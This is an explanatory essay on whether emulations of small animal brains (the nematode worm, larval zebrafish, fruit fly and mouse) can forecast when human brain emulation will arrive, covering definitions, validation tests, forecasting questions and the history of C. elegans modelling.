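# Worm, fish, fly and mouse brain emulation as signs of when human brain emulation will come

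## Why forecasters watch small brains

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that produces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the causes inside that brain, at a chosen level of detail. A simulation, as the field uses the word, only has to match the outputs. Nobody has yet built a complete emulation of any animal's brain, though models of small brains now reproduce parts of what the originals do. Most of the interest is in emulating human brains. People could copy a human brain that ran as software and experiment on it, with large consequences for medicine and the economy, so it matters whether the first one is thirty years away or three hundred. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, said human brain emulation was "likely a few decades away".

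Work on the human brain offers little to check such an estimate against. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), one team recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once from a single probe during brain surgery, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. The report puts the largest piece of human brain mapped down to single connections at about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. People had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

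Models with as many neurons as a human brain exist. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes one with 86 billion simulated neurons, which researchers at Fudan University in China ran in 2024 on 14,000 graphics processors. The run covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed. But the researchers had to guess at the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron five to ten times fewer connections than a real one has. The run tested computing power and did not begin an emulation, so nobody can extrapolate from it to a finished one.

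Forecasters therefore look at animals whose brains are small enough that researchers could finish emulating them. They focus mostly on the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* (about a millimetre long), the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly and the mouse. Emulating any of these brains would be a milestone, meaning a stated achievement in one animal with a test for whether researchers have reached it. Forecasters hope these milestones are also leading indicators, earlier events whose timing helps predict when a later one, here human brain emulation, will happen. It is difficult to judge how much they help.

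### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through its branches and sends out a signal of its own. In most animals that signal is a spike, a voltage pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and occurs either in full or not at all. Neurons in the human cortex often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second at rest. Most of the worm's neurons appear not to spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and the strength of the outgoing signal varies with it.

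Neurons connect at synapses. At a typical synapse, a spike in one cell releases a chemical that makes the next cell more likely to spike (an excitatory connection) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Synapses also differ in strength, and they change with experience. Learning depends on this change, called plasticity. Other chemicals spread beyond a single synapse and alter how whole circuits respond. This is called neuromodulation. A connectome is a full map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses.

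### What an emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three capabilities: recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and running a model built from both.

Recording requires a living animal. Calcium imaging has the widest coverage of any recording method. Researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the glow through a microscope. One group has filmed up to a million neurons across the upper surface of the mouse brain this way. That is under 2% of the mouse's neurons, and the rate of two frames a second is much too slow to catch single spikes.

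Mapping takes place after death. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The Janelia research campus, Google and partners recently used this process to map the brain and central nervous system of a male fly. The map contains about 166,000 neurons (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*).

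For the modelling step, Schons gives the example of a fruit fly model that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024. The group took the wiring diagram of a fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons, and modelled each neuron with a very simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire: the neuron sums its inputs, loses charge over time and spikes when the total crosses a threshold. When the group activated the neurons that respond to sugar, activity spread to the cells that drive feeding, in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Most of the simulated neurons stayed silent, and the model did not reproduce flight, courtship or learning.

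A wiring diagram alone is not enough to build such models well. In a comment quoted in Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), David Dalrymple, who was starting a worm project at MIT, compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component symbol removed and only the wires left. It leaves out how strong each synapse is, whether it excites or inhibits, and how quickly a cell recovers after firing. Even a simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 adjustable values, according to Schons. Modellers adjust these values until the model's activity resembles activity recorded from the animal, and they need other recordings, not used in the fitting, to check the result.

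Computing power is a smaller obstacle to emulating small brains than one might expect. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has. But modellers lack the data to set their models' parameters.

### Five brains compared

The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the ratios are calculated from those figures. Each ratio compares an animal with the one in the next row.

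| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Ratio to next, neurons | Ratio to next, volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | about 330 | about 40 |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | about 500 | about 11,000 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | about 1,200 | about 2,200–3,300 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.0–1.4 million mm³ | – | – |

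The steps are uneven. The fish and the fly are almost level, and their order depends on the measure, since the fly has more neurons but the fish has the larger brain. The other three steps are very large. The neuron count grows by about 8.5 factors of ten from worm to human, and emulating the fly would cover about 2.7 of them. The table doesn't show whether each tenfold increase is equally hard.

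Other animals could fill some of the gaps. In *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation*, Collins suggests the honeybee, with about a million neurons, and the Etruscan shrew, a mammal with a brain of about 80 mm³, roughly a sixth the size of the mouse's. Between mouse and human he lists the rat (about 1,765 mm³), the marmoset (8,000 mm³) and the macaque (100,000 mm³). He expects a reasonably straightforward progression from simple to complex brains, though perhaps not a strictly linear one. Forecasts mostly ignore these intermediate species, so a forecaster who relies on the usual five has no checkpoint between the mouse brain and the human brain, which has 1,200 times as many neurons.

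### From a test of feasibility to a gauge of progress

The ladder of species goes back to a workshop that Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held in May 2007. In the roadmap that followed, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) accepted that a technology that exists only in theory invites claims nobody can test. They adopted the writer Nick Szabo's recommendation that designers of such a technology list their untested assumptions and propose experiments to reduce the uncertainty.

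Many of those experiments use small animals. In the roadmap's first phase, researchers develop their methods on partial scans and small models and find out how much biological detail an emulation needs. In the second phase, they apply the methods to increasingly complex brains, provided these "prove to be scalable". The milestones are, in order, a simple organism with a fixed set of cells, such as *C. elegans*; an invertebrate that can learn; a mouse or rat; a larger mammal; and a human.

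Sandberg and Bostrom gave each animal emulation its own purpose. If researchers trained an insect or a snail before scanning it, they could check whether the emulation kept the trained responses. A mouse emulation would show that the approach works on mammalian anatomy, and a larger mammal would show how well memory, skill and individuality survive the process. Sandberg and Bostrom also said that the first organism emulation might skip the worm and start with a more complex invertebrate. They mainly wanted to know whether emulation could work and at what level of detail. To estimate dates, they proposed calculating when scanning and computing resources would be sufficient.

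Sandberg and Bostrom's list of capabilities also differed from the current one: it had scanning, translation (turning the scan into a model) and simulation, but no separate entry for recording a living brain. Their plan needed the scan to reveal how each neuron behaves, which they named as one of their main uncertainties. The current list includes recording separately, which matters for forecasting because recording is the capability that depends most on which animal is studied.

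Kaufman used the worm to gauge progress on brain emulation. He reasoned that the human brain is so far beyond present methods that progress towards emulating it is hard to judge. The worm has only 302 neurons by the usual count and a wiring map dating from 1986, so if human emulation were close, worm emulation should be finished or nearly finished. He found several attempts that had stopped short of a complete model, and scaled up the time already spent to estimate, roughly, that human emulation was some centuries away. A follow-up post ten years later, *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), described his review as using the worm "as an indicator of WBE research progress". By 2026 the Allen Institute was presenting five increasingly complex organisms, from worm to human, as a way for scientists to gauge their progress.

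### The inference and the evidence that bears on it

Written out, the reasoning behind this practice has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The same methods serve every species.
2. Difficulty rises with the size of the brain.
3. So the dates at which researchers finish small brains inform the dates for large ones.

The evidence that methods carry over between species is stronger for some capabilities than for others. Schons writes that the mapping pipeline of slicing, imaging and reconstruction generally works across species, with scale, cost and labour as the main obstacles. He says recording techniques do not transfer easily, because the genetic tools for making neurons glow may not exist for a given animal, the animal may not tolerate being held still, or its neurons may be too deep for a microscope to reach.

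Brain tissue scatters light, which limits imaging of single cells to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore judge whole-brain recording at that resolution physically infeasible in mice for now. They propose a "detail-first" strategy: measure everything in worms, fish and flies, learn how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its behaviour, and then use that knowledge in brains too large to record. For this to work, research on small animals has to produce both tools and a predictive rule that holds in mammals. Worm neurons signal smoothly and mostly without spikes, which is one reason a rule learned from them might not apply to mammals.

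Data storage provides the plainest support for the premise that difficulty rises with size. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a whole worm would fill 4 to 12 terabytes, those of a mouse brain about a million terabytes, and those of a human brain at least two thousand times as much as the mouse brain. Hardware requirements rise similarly. Schons estimates that the simplest sort of model would need about 20 graphics processors for a mouse and 20,000 for a human.

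Smaller brains are not always easier to record. The best worm recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons, while recordings in the larval zebrafish, which has over 300 times as many neurons, reach about 80% of the brain. The fish is easier to record because it is transparent and stays still in a gel. As the worm crawls, its head swings by nearly twice the head's width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. The fly's brain has half the volume of the fish's, but air-filled breathing tubes run through it and scatter the light used for imaging.

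Two researchers had already disagreed about whether a smaller brain is easier to emulate, in replies that Kaufman published in 2011. Ken Hayworth, who works on brain scanning, thought that a well-studied piece of mammalian brain such as the retina might be far easier to emulate than the worm "despite its smaller size", because nobody even knew whether many of the worm's synapses excite or inhibit. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a volunteer project to model the animal, answered that no part of a mammal's brain was known in nearly as much detail as the worm, and that the inputs and outputs of a piece of mammalian tissue would be much harder to identify. They disagreed about which gaps in knowledge were the greater obstacle, and neuron counts do not measure those gaps.

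The record of milestone dates so far is short and irregular. The worm's wiring map appeared in 1986 and that of a whole adult fly brain in 2024, while the zebrafish, which has fewer neurons than the fly, still had no proofread map in late 2025. Such dates depend partly on effort and money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and they expect a mouse emulation to trigger massive investment in human emulation. If they are right, the date of a mouse emulation would matter to forecasters for financial as well as technical reasons, and progress before it could be a poor guide to the pace afterwards.

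All of this assumes that people can recognise a milestone when they reach it. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The simulated fly walked like a real one, but the team called the result "biologically meaningless". A forecaster who judged by the walking alone would have wrongly recorded it as an emulated animal.

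## What would count as emulating an animal

In 2014 the news site Science Alert reported that a team had uploaded the worm *C. elegans* to a computer. Kaufman replied in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* that the team had built a robot that could do some of the things a worm does. In March 2026 the head of the brain emulation company Eon Systems appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Carboncopies Foundation rebutted the claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

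The two sides largely agreed about what Eon's software did. Eon Systems itself wrote in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that learning was largely missing from the model and that its staff had set some of the links between brain and body by hand. The two sides disagreed about how much a model must do before anyone may call it an upload, the popular word for an emulation of a particular brain. Nobody can therefore say whether the worm has been emulated, or when it will be, without first specifying a test.

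### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between a simulation and an emulation with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model would imitate the writer's style and opinions well. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Many different mechanisms could have produced the same diary, because it contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Similarly, a film of a crawling worm contains far too little information to determine the state of the worm's brain.

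Sandberg and Bostrom put the distinction in mathematical form. A brain has a state *x*, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule *f* that depends on the inputs *I*, and a second rule *g* turns the state into outputs *O*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

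No model of a brain is likely to meet the strict version. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies that start in slightly different states soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors must be smaller than the brain's own noise. A model that meets this standard does something the animal might have done, though perhaps not what it did on that occasion. A fair test should therefore compare the difference between model and animal with the difference between two trials of the same animal.

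The definition also doesn't specify how much detail the rule *f* should contain. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need something between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each cell, but the question is still unsettled.

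Some philosophers distinguish simulating a brain from duplicating it. In *Duplicating the Brain*, a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate has the same relevant physical properties and causal processes. By that standard, even a perfect emulation on an ordinary computer would arguably be a simulation. The distinction matters little for forecasting, because the milestones concern how a model functions, not what it is made of.

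### The minimum for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues tried to make the distinction usable by defining a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model needs to count as an emulation. They grade models on seven properties, each with four levels. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that accompanies their full text, describes the minimum, and the table sets it beside the two ends of each scale.

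| Property | Lowest level | Highest level | Stated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | random or artificial | complete connectome with verified synapses | accurate connectome |
| Share of neurons | a small circuit | roughly the whole body | nearly all neurons |
| Cell types | one | diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | diverse cell types |
| Plasticity | none | connections grow and disappear | none stated |
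| Neuron detail | artificial units without spikes | neurons divided into compartments | point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | none | interacting systems with feedback | none stated |
| Time resolution | none, or only "before" and "after" | microseconds or faster | timescale of spikes |

A point neuron, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, is a model cell with no shape, so all its inputs arrive at one place. A compartment model divides the cell and its branches into sections, each with its own voltage.

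Connectivity is the only property for which the minimum clearly requires the highest level on the scale. The minimum does not mention plasticity or neuromodulation, so a model that never learns could qualify. The 2024 Berkeley model of the fly brain already comes close. It is weakest on cell types, because it distinguishes mainly between excitatory and inhibitory neurons. A forecaster who used this minimum as the test could reasonably record the fly milestone as almost reached.

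That would misuse the list, however. Zanichelli and colleagues say that meeting the minimum shows nothing about whether a model is accurate, and that accuracy has to be measured separately against the animal. They also grade a model's outputs separately, for instance on whether it copes with situations unlike those used to build it and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years. They scored published models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and no model did well on all of them.

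Their two texts define "whole brain" differently. The full text sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons in the brain, and the website at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. For a worm with 302 neurons, the thresholds are 272 and 287 neurons. Current worm models do not come near either figure. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a prominent model of the worm's brain, body and surroundings that includes only 136 neurons, or 45%.

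Which neurons the total includes matters more. A model of the fly's brain alone would have about 140,000 neurons, or about 84% of the 166,000 in the recent map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It would pass either threshold if only the brain counts, but fail both if the cord counts too. The cord contains the motor neurons for the legs, so anyone who wants an emulated fly to walk using its own nervous system has a reason to count it.

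### Four tests, and the false models that could pass them

Researchers have to compare a model with the animal to show that the two work alike, because a list of the model's ingredients cannot show this. The four main tests are whether the model behaves like the animal, whether it predicts recordings not used to build it, whether it predicts the effects of interfering with neurons, and whether it reproduces something that one individual learned. A useful way to compare these tests is to ask what sort of wrong model could still pass each one.

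Behaviour is the easiest criterion to check and to fake. The simulated fly that walked under the control of a worm's connectome passed a behavioural test. Carboncopies points out more generally that if the body model already contains routines for balancing and walking, even a random number generator can appear to drive a fly.

A wrong model can also pass a behavioral test when it has no body. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports a pilot experiment on the fly's compass, a group of neurons that tracks the direction the fly is heading. The experimenters trained some networks with the real wiring and others in which they had moved up to 70% of the connections. Over 40 time steps, the most heavily scrambled networks held a heading as well as those with the real wiring. The difference appeared only in the networks' internal activity,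 which formed a ring in the four networks with real wiring that had learned the task but in none of the 12 scrambled networks. A ring is what one would expect of a compass, since headings run in a circle.

Researchers can instead fit a model to part of a recording and see how well it predicts the rest, as a benchmark for the larval zebrafish does. This is a harder test, because the model has to predict many neurons accurately at once. But a model can predict activity well and still be wrong about what causes it. Suppose neuron A excites both B and C, and B responds slightly sooner. B's activity then predicts C's, and a model with a false connection from B to C will predict well as long as nobody disturbs the circuit. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of undisturbed activity often cannot determine a model's parameters uniquely.

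A connectome rules out some wrong connections, but a model that matches it can still be wrong about how a circuit works. *FlyHack* (2026) examined a model of the fly's visual system in which the connectome determines which neurons connect and training sets the remaining values. Separately trained versions of the model met the same criterion using different circuits, and the behaviours tested did not isolate any effect of the wiring.

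One remedy is to run the same test on a model with scrambled wiring. If it scores as well as the model with the real wiring, the score is not evidence that the real one has captured the animal's circuits. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) made this comparison for the fly larva, using random rewirings that kept each neuron's number of connections and the overall set of connection strengths. The larval model's gross response depended only on those statistics, but the routing of its inputs depended on the exact wiring.

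An experimenter can expose a false cause directly by interfering with neurons, which in the example above means switching on B alone and seeing whether C responds. In Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, published in 2025, a researcher who works on the worm makes intervention part of the definition of success. The model worm has to behave like a real worm on a real plate, respond in the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and keep doing so without accumulating errors. The researcher argues that the Berkeley fly model does not meet this standard, because it predicts how particular groups of neurons behave and not how the whole brain functions. The model therefore falls well short of this definition, although it nearly satisfies another published one.

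Even this test has gaps, because nobody can try every disturbance. The worm's neurons form about 45,000 pairs and 4.5 million sets of three. A model fitted to the effects of single neurons could be little more than a table of those effects, and it might fail when two neurons are active together. In the Federation of American Scientists' *A Focused Research Organization to Measure Complete Neuronal Input-Output Functions*, Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania proposed a project to close this gap. The team would control all the inputs to each worm neuron, measure how the neuron combines them, and build models that predict its response. Kording notes that nobody has done this completely in any animal.

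### Kaufman's trained worms

The remaining test concerns memory. Kaufman pointed out in 2014 that worms can learn, for example, that a certain temperature means food, and will then seek out that temperature. They grow no new neurons or connections when they learn this, so Kaufman concluded that the strengths of existing connections must change. Every worm model at the time used fixed strengths, which nobody had measured in a real worm. Some modellers had searched for values that produced wormlike movement, while the robot's builders appeared to have set every connection to plus one or minus one.

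Kaufman then described an experiment that would persuade him:

1. Train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way, and a second group to respond in the opposite way.
2. Scan the worms in both groups and build a computer model from each scan.
3. Present the simulated stimulus to the models, and see whether each responds as its original did.
4. Show that the models can also learn similar things in their simulated environment.

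The third step detects a model that represents only the average worm. Such a model gives the same response whichever group the scan came from, so with equal groups it is right exactly half the time. A model that guesses is also right half the time on average, and has about one chance in a thousand of getting ten worms right in a row. The people who build the models should not know which training each worm received, because they could unintentionally tune the result.

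A wrong model could pass the first three steps. If training left one obvious trace, such as a change in a single synapse, a modeller could find it in the scan and use it to set a switch in an otherwise poor model. The copies would then differ in the right way but be wrong about nearly everything else. The fourth step makes this harder because a switch cannot learn. Kaufman called success in the copying experiment "good progress" but did not say it would be enough.

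The four tests therefore cannot be ranked so that passing a higher one implies passing all those below it. A model could predict every response of an untrained worm to stimulation without containing any particular worm's memories. Another could reproduce one trained response but fail to predict what happens when an experimenter switches on a neuron.

### A typical worm or a particular one

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed levels of success in brain emulation. The first levels are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines the two, which they regarded as important milestones but not as emulations. The next level is a functional emulation, which produces a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as sleeping and waking states. A "species generic" emulation produces the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. An "individual" emulation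 resembles the brain it came from more closely than it resembles any other brain, and retains most of the original's memories and skills. Someone who knew the original animal should be able to recognise its emulation.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 list requires even a generic emulation to have full learning capacity, which the 2025 minimum does not. A model with fixed connections could therefore be a minimal emulation by the 2025 standard without reaching the generic level of the 2008 list.

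Most existing models are also generic in that their data come from several animals. The 1986 worm connectome is a composite of five worms, so a model based on it doesn't copy any individual worm. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms, but these maps still lack the strengths of the connections. Carboncopies points out that the visual system in Eon's demonstration is generic too, because modellers built it from a template averaged over many repeated copies of the same circuit and then trained it on a task. Carboncopies reserves the word "upload" for a model that carries the memories or synaptic strengths of an individual.

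Emulating a generic worm would still be a large achievement, and would be enough for most research on how nervous systems work. But it would not test whether a scan can recover what an animal has learned, which anyone hoping to copy a particular person would need to know.

### What the forecasting questions ask

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has several questions about the worm. They sound alike, but the events they describe could happen decades apart.

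Metaculus' *Before 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020) sets the test as "the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists". This could mean any of the four tests, depending on the experts. Kaufman would want trained worms, while others might accept a generic model that responds correctly to stimulation. A forecaster therefore has to predict the judges' standards as well as scientific progress.

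Metaculus' *When will a digital model of the C. elegans nervous system reproduce* sets a behavioural test, requiring a model to reproduce the animal's full behavioural repertoire with at least 90% accuracy. This is a broad requirement, and if the repertoire includes learning, a model with fixed connections would fail. But a model of a generic worm could pass, and so could one that produced the right behaviour through the wrong mechanisms. The accuracy score also depends on how one weights the behaviours. A worm spends much of its time crawling, so a model that did little else correctly might score well on a simple average over time.

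Two further questions concern Kording's proposed project and apply only if it received funding by 2025. Metaculus' *Assuming the neuronal input-output FRO is funded by 2025, will a model* (2023) requires a model to predict, before 2031, what every neuron will do when one is stimulated. The model need not learn, control a body or match any particular worm, and the wording does not require it to predict what happens when several neurons are stimulated together. Metaculus' *Assuming the neuronal input-output FRO is funded by 2025, will a tool* (2023) requires only a device that can disturb neurons in the worm while recording from all of them, not a model. Forecasters gave the tool an 80% chance and the model 25%, so they evidently regarded collecting the data and building a model from it as very different achievements.

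None of these questions explicitly requires a copy of an individual's memory. Averaging their dates would combine answers about different events.

### Attempts to agree on a standard

In March 2026 Eon Systems said it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, and expected to share it in the "medium-term future". It does not appear to have done so by early December. Carboncopies is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge with a similar aim, and acknowledges that the field has no agreed list of success criteria.

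The fullest proposal so far, Linssen and Koene's *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025), concerns human brains. It defines fidelity as how closely a model's results match the original's across a battery of tests. Some tests would compare neural activity, including how often neurons fire, the intervals between spikes and how much cells fire together. Others would compare skills, memory and behaviour. The emulation should match the original's level of skill rather than exceed it, so the emulation of a person with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Linssen and Koene say that no standard battery exists for either kind of test, that nobody knows which scores would be adequate, and that passing even a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient.

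Researchers have begun to publish narrower tools for small animals. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) cites a benchmark that Cho released in 2026 to test the behaviour of whole-connectome simulations, using scrambled wirings as controls. The controls help with the problem that the compass experiment exposed, but the benchmark still evaluates models by their behaviour.

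Another difficulty is where to set the pass mark. *ApproxBrain* (2026) uses a published model of 4,604 neurons in the fly's nerve cord, which counts as adequate if the rhythm in its motor neurons scores at least 0.5. Models scoring 0.49 and 0.51 therefore get opposite verdicts, though they hardly differ. *ApproxBrain* keeps the score but replaces the pass mark with a curve relating fidelity to the resources required. Forecasters would learn more from a series of such curves, since they could see models improving for years before any passed.

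## The nematode worm: a wiring map since 1986 and still no emulation

The biologist Sydney Brenner chose to study *C. elegans* because it is small and simple. In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and others in Brenner's research group published a nearly complete map of its nervous system. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the group tried to trace the neurons on a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, found it too weak, and went back to coloured pens and printed microscope images. The map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are pores that let current pass directly between cells.

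The map had a large gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney and colleagues (2011) pointed out that people who needed a full diagram had filled the gap by assuming, without justification, that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest. Their own map closed most of the gap. In 2019 another team remapped both sexes and estimated the size of each synapse from the number of slices it spanned. Biologists still cannot emulate the worm, although they know its wiring better than any other animal's.

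### Wires without component symbols

Most of the difficulty comes from what a connectome leaves out. In *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, Dalrymple compared a connectome to a circuit diagram without its component symbols. An engineer could see that a wire joined two points, but not whether there was a resistor or a transistor between them, or what its rating was, so the same diagram could describe many different devices.

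The most basic information missing from the wiring map is the sign of each synapse, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. The chemical a neuron releases gives a clue, and *A neurotransmitter atlas of C. elegans males and hermaphrodites* (Wang, Vidal and colleagues, 2024) catalogues these chemicals. But the effect also depends on the receiving cell. The head neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine, which excites many cells but inhibits SAAD's target OLL, because OLL has a channel that lets in chloride when acetylcholine arrives. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, confirmed the inhibition by switching on a SAAD neuron and watching OLL's activity fall. In another pair, the sensory neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY but excites it instead, because the two also communicate by neuropeptides,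 which are small signalling molecules made from proteins.

The map doesn't give the strength of the synapses either, because strength is a property of a working connection. Modellers often use the number or size of the synapses between two cells as a substitute.

Each neuron also has its own electrical properties, such as how much charge its membrane stores and how quickly it recovers. For decades researchers could measure these only by patch clamping, in which they press a fine electrode against a cell. They can record from only about three cells at a time, and they have to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and hold the animal still, so they have patch-clamp data for only a small part of the nervous system.

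These properties matter more in the worm than in most animals because so many of its neurons signal by graded voltage. A simple model of a spiking neuron needs little more than a threshold and a leak rate, but a model of a graded neuron must specify how much signal the neuron sends at every voltage in its range. The worm's motor neurons appear to lack the sodium channels that produce spikes in other animals. Yet some of its neurons, including motor neurons involved in defecation, fire all-or-nothing, calcium-dependent pulses, so a single rule for all 302 neurons would be wrong for some of them.

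Some signals do not travel through the wiring. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, many of which drift through the fluid between cells until they reach a neuron with the right receptor. Biologists have identified 461 matching pairs of peptide and receptor. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) used such data to map which neurons could signal to which others this way. Researchers still have to find out which of these possible connections the worm uses.

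Finally, a wiring map records one moment. Learning changes both the properties of neurons and the strengths of their connections, and nobody knows the rules for these changes.

### Early models and the values they invented

The first attempts at a complete worm model came in the late 1990s. NemaSys, at the University of Oregon, was meant to include the body, every neuron, every synapse and all the senses, but no simulation was ever published. A Japanese group began the Perfect *C. elegans* Project in 1998 and produced only an initial report on an unfinished model.

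A group at Hiroshima University went further in about 2004. It combined a simulated body with a model of the neurons that control movement, and aimed to make the simulated worm back away from a poke on the head. The group knew the wiring but not the connection strengths, so it used machine learning to search for strengths that produced this response. The simulated worm did back away, but the group had chosen the strengths to make it do so, so its response was not evidence that a real worm has the same strengths.

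Researchers disagreed about whether it was worth building models with so much missing. David Hall, who had helped collect the wiring data, advised against simulating the worm from the existing data, according to Hayworth in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*. Larson replied that a model is a good place to keep track of what is missing. Modellers could enter provisional values for the signs of synapses and correct them later, and experimenters would see which measurements to make next. He added that methods for reading the signs already existed, but that government agencies had little interest in funding their use on the worm.

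Larson's own project, OpenWorm, began with a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain, which the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter on 1 January 2010. Larson saw the post, and by early 2011 the two had a team. The 2014 paper *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues) describes interchangeable modules that contributors could improve separately, including one for the neurons and one for a soft body moving through fluid. The team took the wiring from electron microscopy. Patch-clamp recordings covered only some of the worm's ion channels (the pores that carry current through a cell's membrane), so the team inferred many of the other values from related channels in other animals.

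The resulting worm could crawl, but in the version OpenWorm described in 2018, signals passed only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm had no sensory feedback from its movements. Finding food by smell, seeking a preferred temperature and learning were still goals. Larson told CNN in 2015 that the project was 20 to 30 percent of the way to where it needed to be. Asterisk's 2025 history of the field reports little progress towards a scientific whole-brain model over the next ten years and attributes this to a lack of data.

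### Nemaload, money and missing tools

Dalrymple thought that modelling could not replace the missing measurements. In his MIT project, Nemaload, he planned to use optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons respond to light, to switch individual neurons on and off thousands of times and record how the others reacted. Software would analyse each result and choose the next neuron to test. He expected to finish within two or three years, but he abandoned the project in 2012 without building the automated system.

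Dalrymple cancelled his project partly for lack of money. A commenter on *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* quotes him as later saying that with "$1 million seed" he would not have had to cancel when he did. Asterisk's history gives more weight to timing, because in 2013 the tools for watching a whole living nervous system either did not exist or were not ready for practical use.

The dates of later inventions support the second explanation. The bright calcium indicators that made whole-brain imaging practical came out between 2013 and 2015. NeuroPAL, a strain of worm whose neurons glow in different colours so that researchers can identify them, followed in 2021. That year Dalrymple wrote that he still could not find a published study that combined imaging of the whole nervous system with controlled stimulation of single cells. A million dollars in 2012 might have kept Nemaload going, but probably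 would not have bought a full set of measurements.

For most of the time between 1986 and 2012, few people were trying to emulate the worm, and none of them could take the measurements they needed. This matters for anyone who uses the worm to judge how hard emulation is, because the period did not amount to 26 years of sustained effort.

### Switching on one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues at Princeton University eventually ran an experiment much like the one Dalrymple had wanted. They bred worms in which every neuron responded to purple light and also carried a calcium indicator. They held each worm still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a laser pulse of less than a second at a single neuron and filmed how the others responded.

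Combining results from 113 worms gave response measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately. That is 66% of the possible pairs among the head's 188 neurons, and about a quarter of those in the whole animal. Of the measured pairs, 1,310 (6%) passed a strict statistical test for functional connection, which required consistent responses. Many of the others showed some activity, but not reliably enough to count. The same pair often responded differently from one trial to the next, and sometimes the sign of the response changed.

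The team tested whether the wiring map could have predicted these results. Signals can reach a neuron indirectly as well as directly, so the team could not simply compare the map with the results. Instead, it built a standard model from the connectome, with connection strengths based on synapse counts and signs estimated from gene activity. It then stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the responses with the real ones.

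Pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to have larger measured responses, but it predicted the size of each response poorly. The team scored the predictions with R², which equals 1 for perfect predictions. The model scored below 0, which means its predictions were worse than assuming the average response for every pair.

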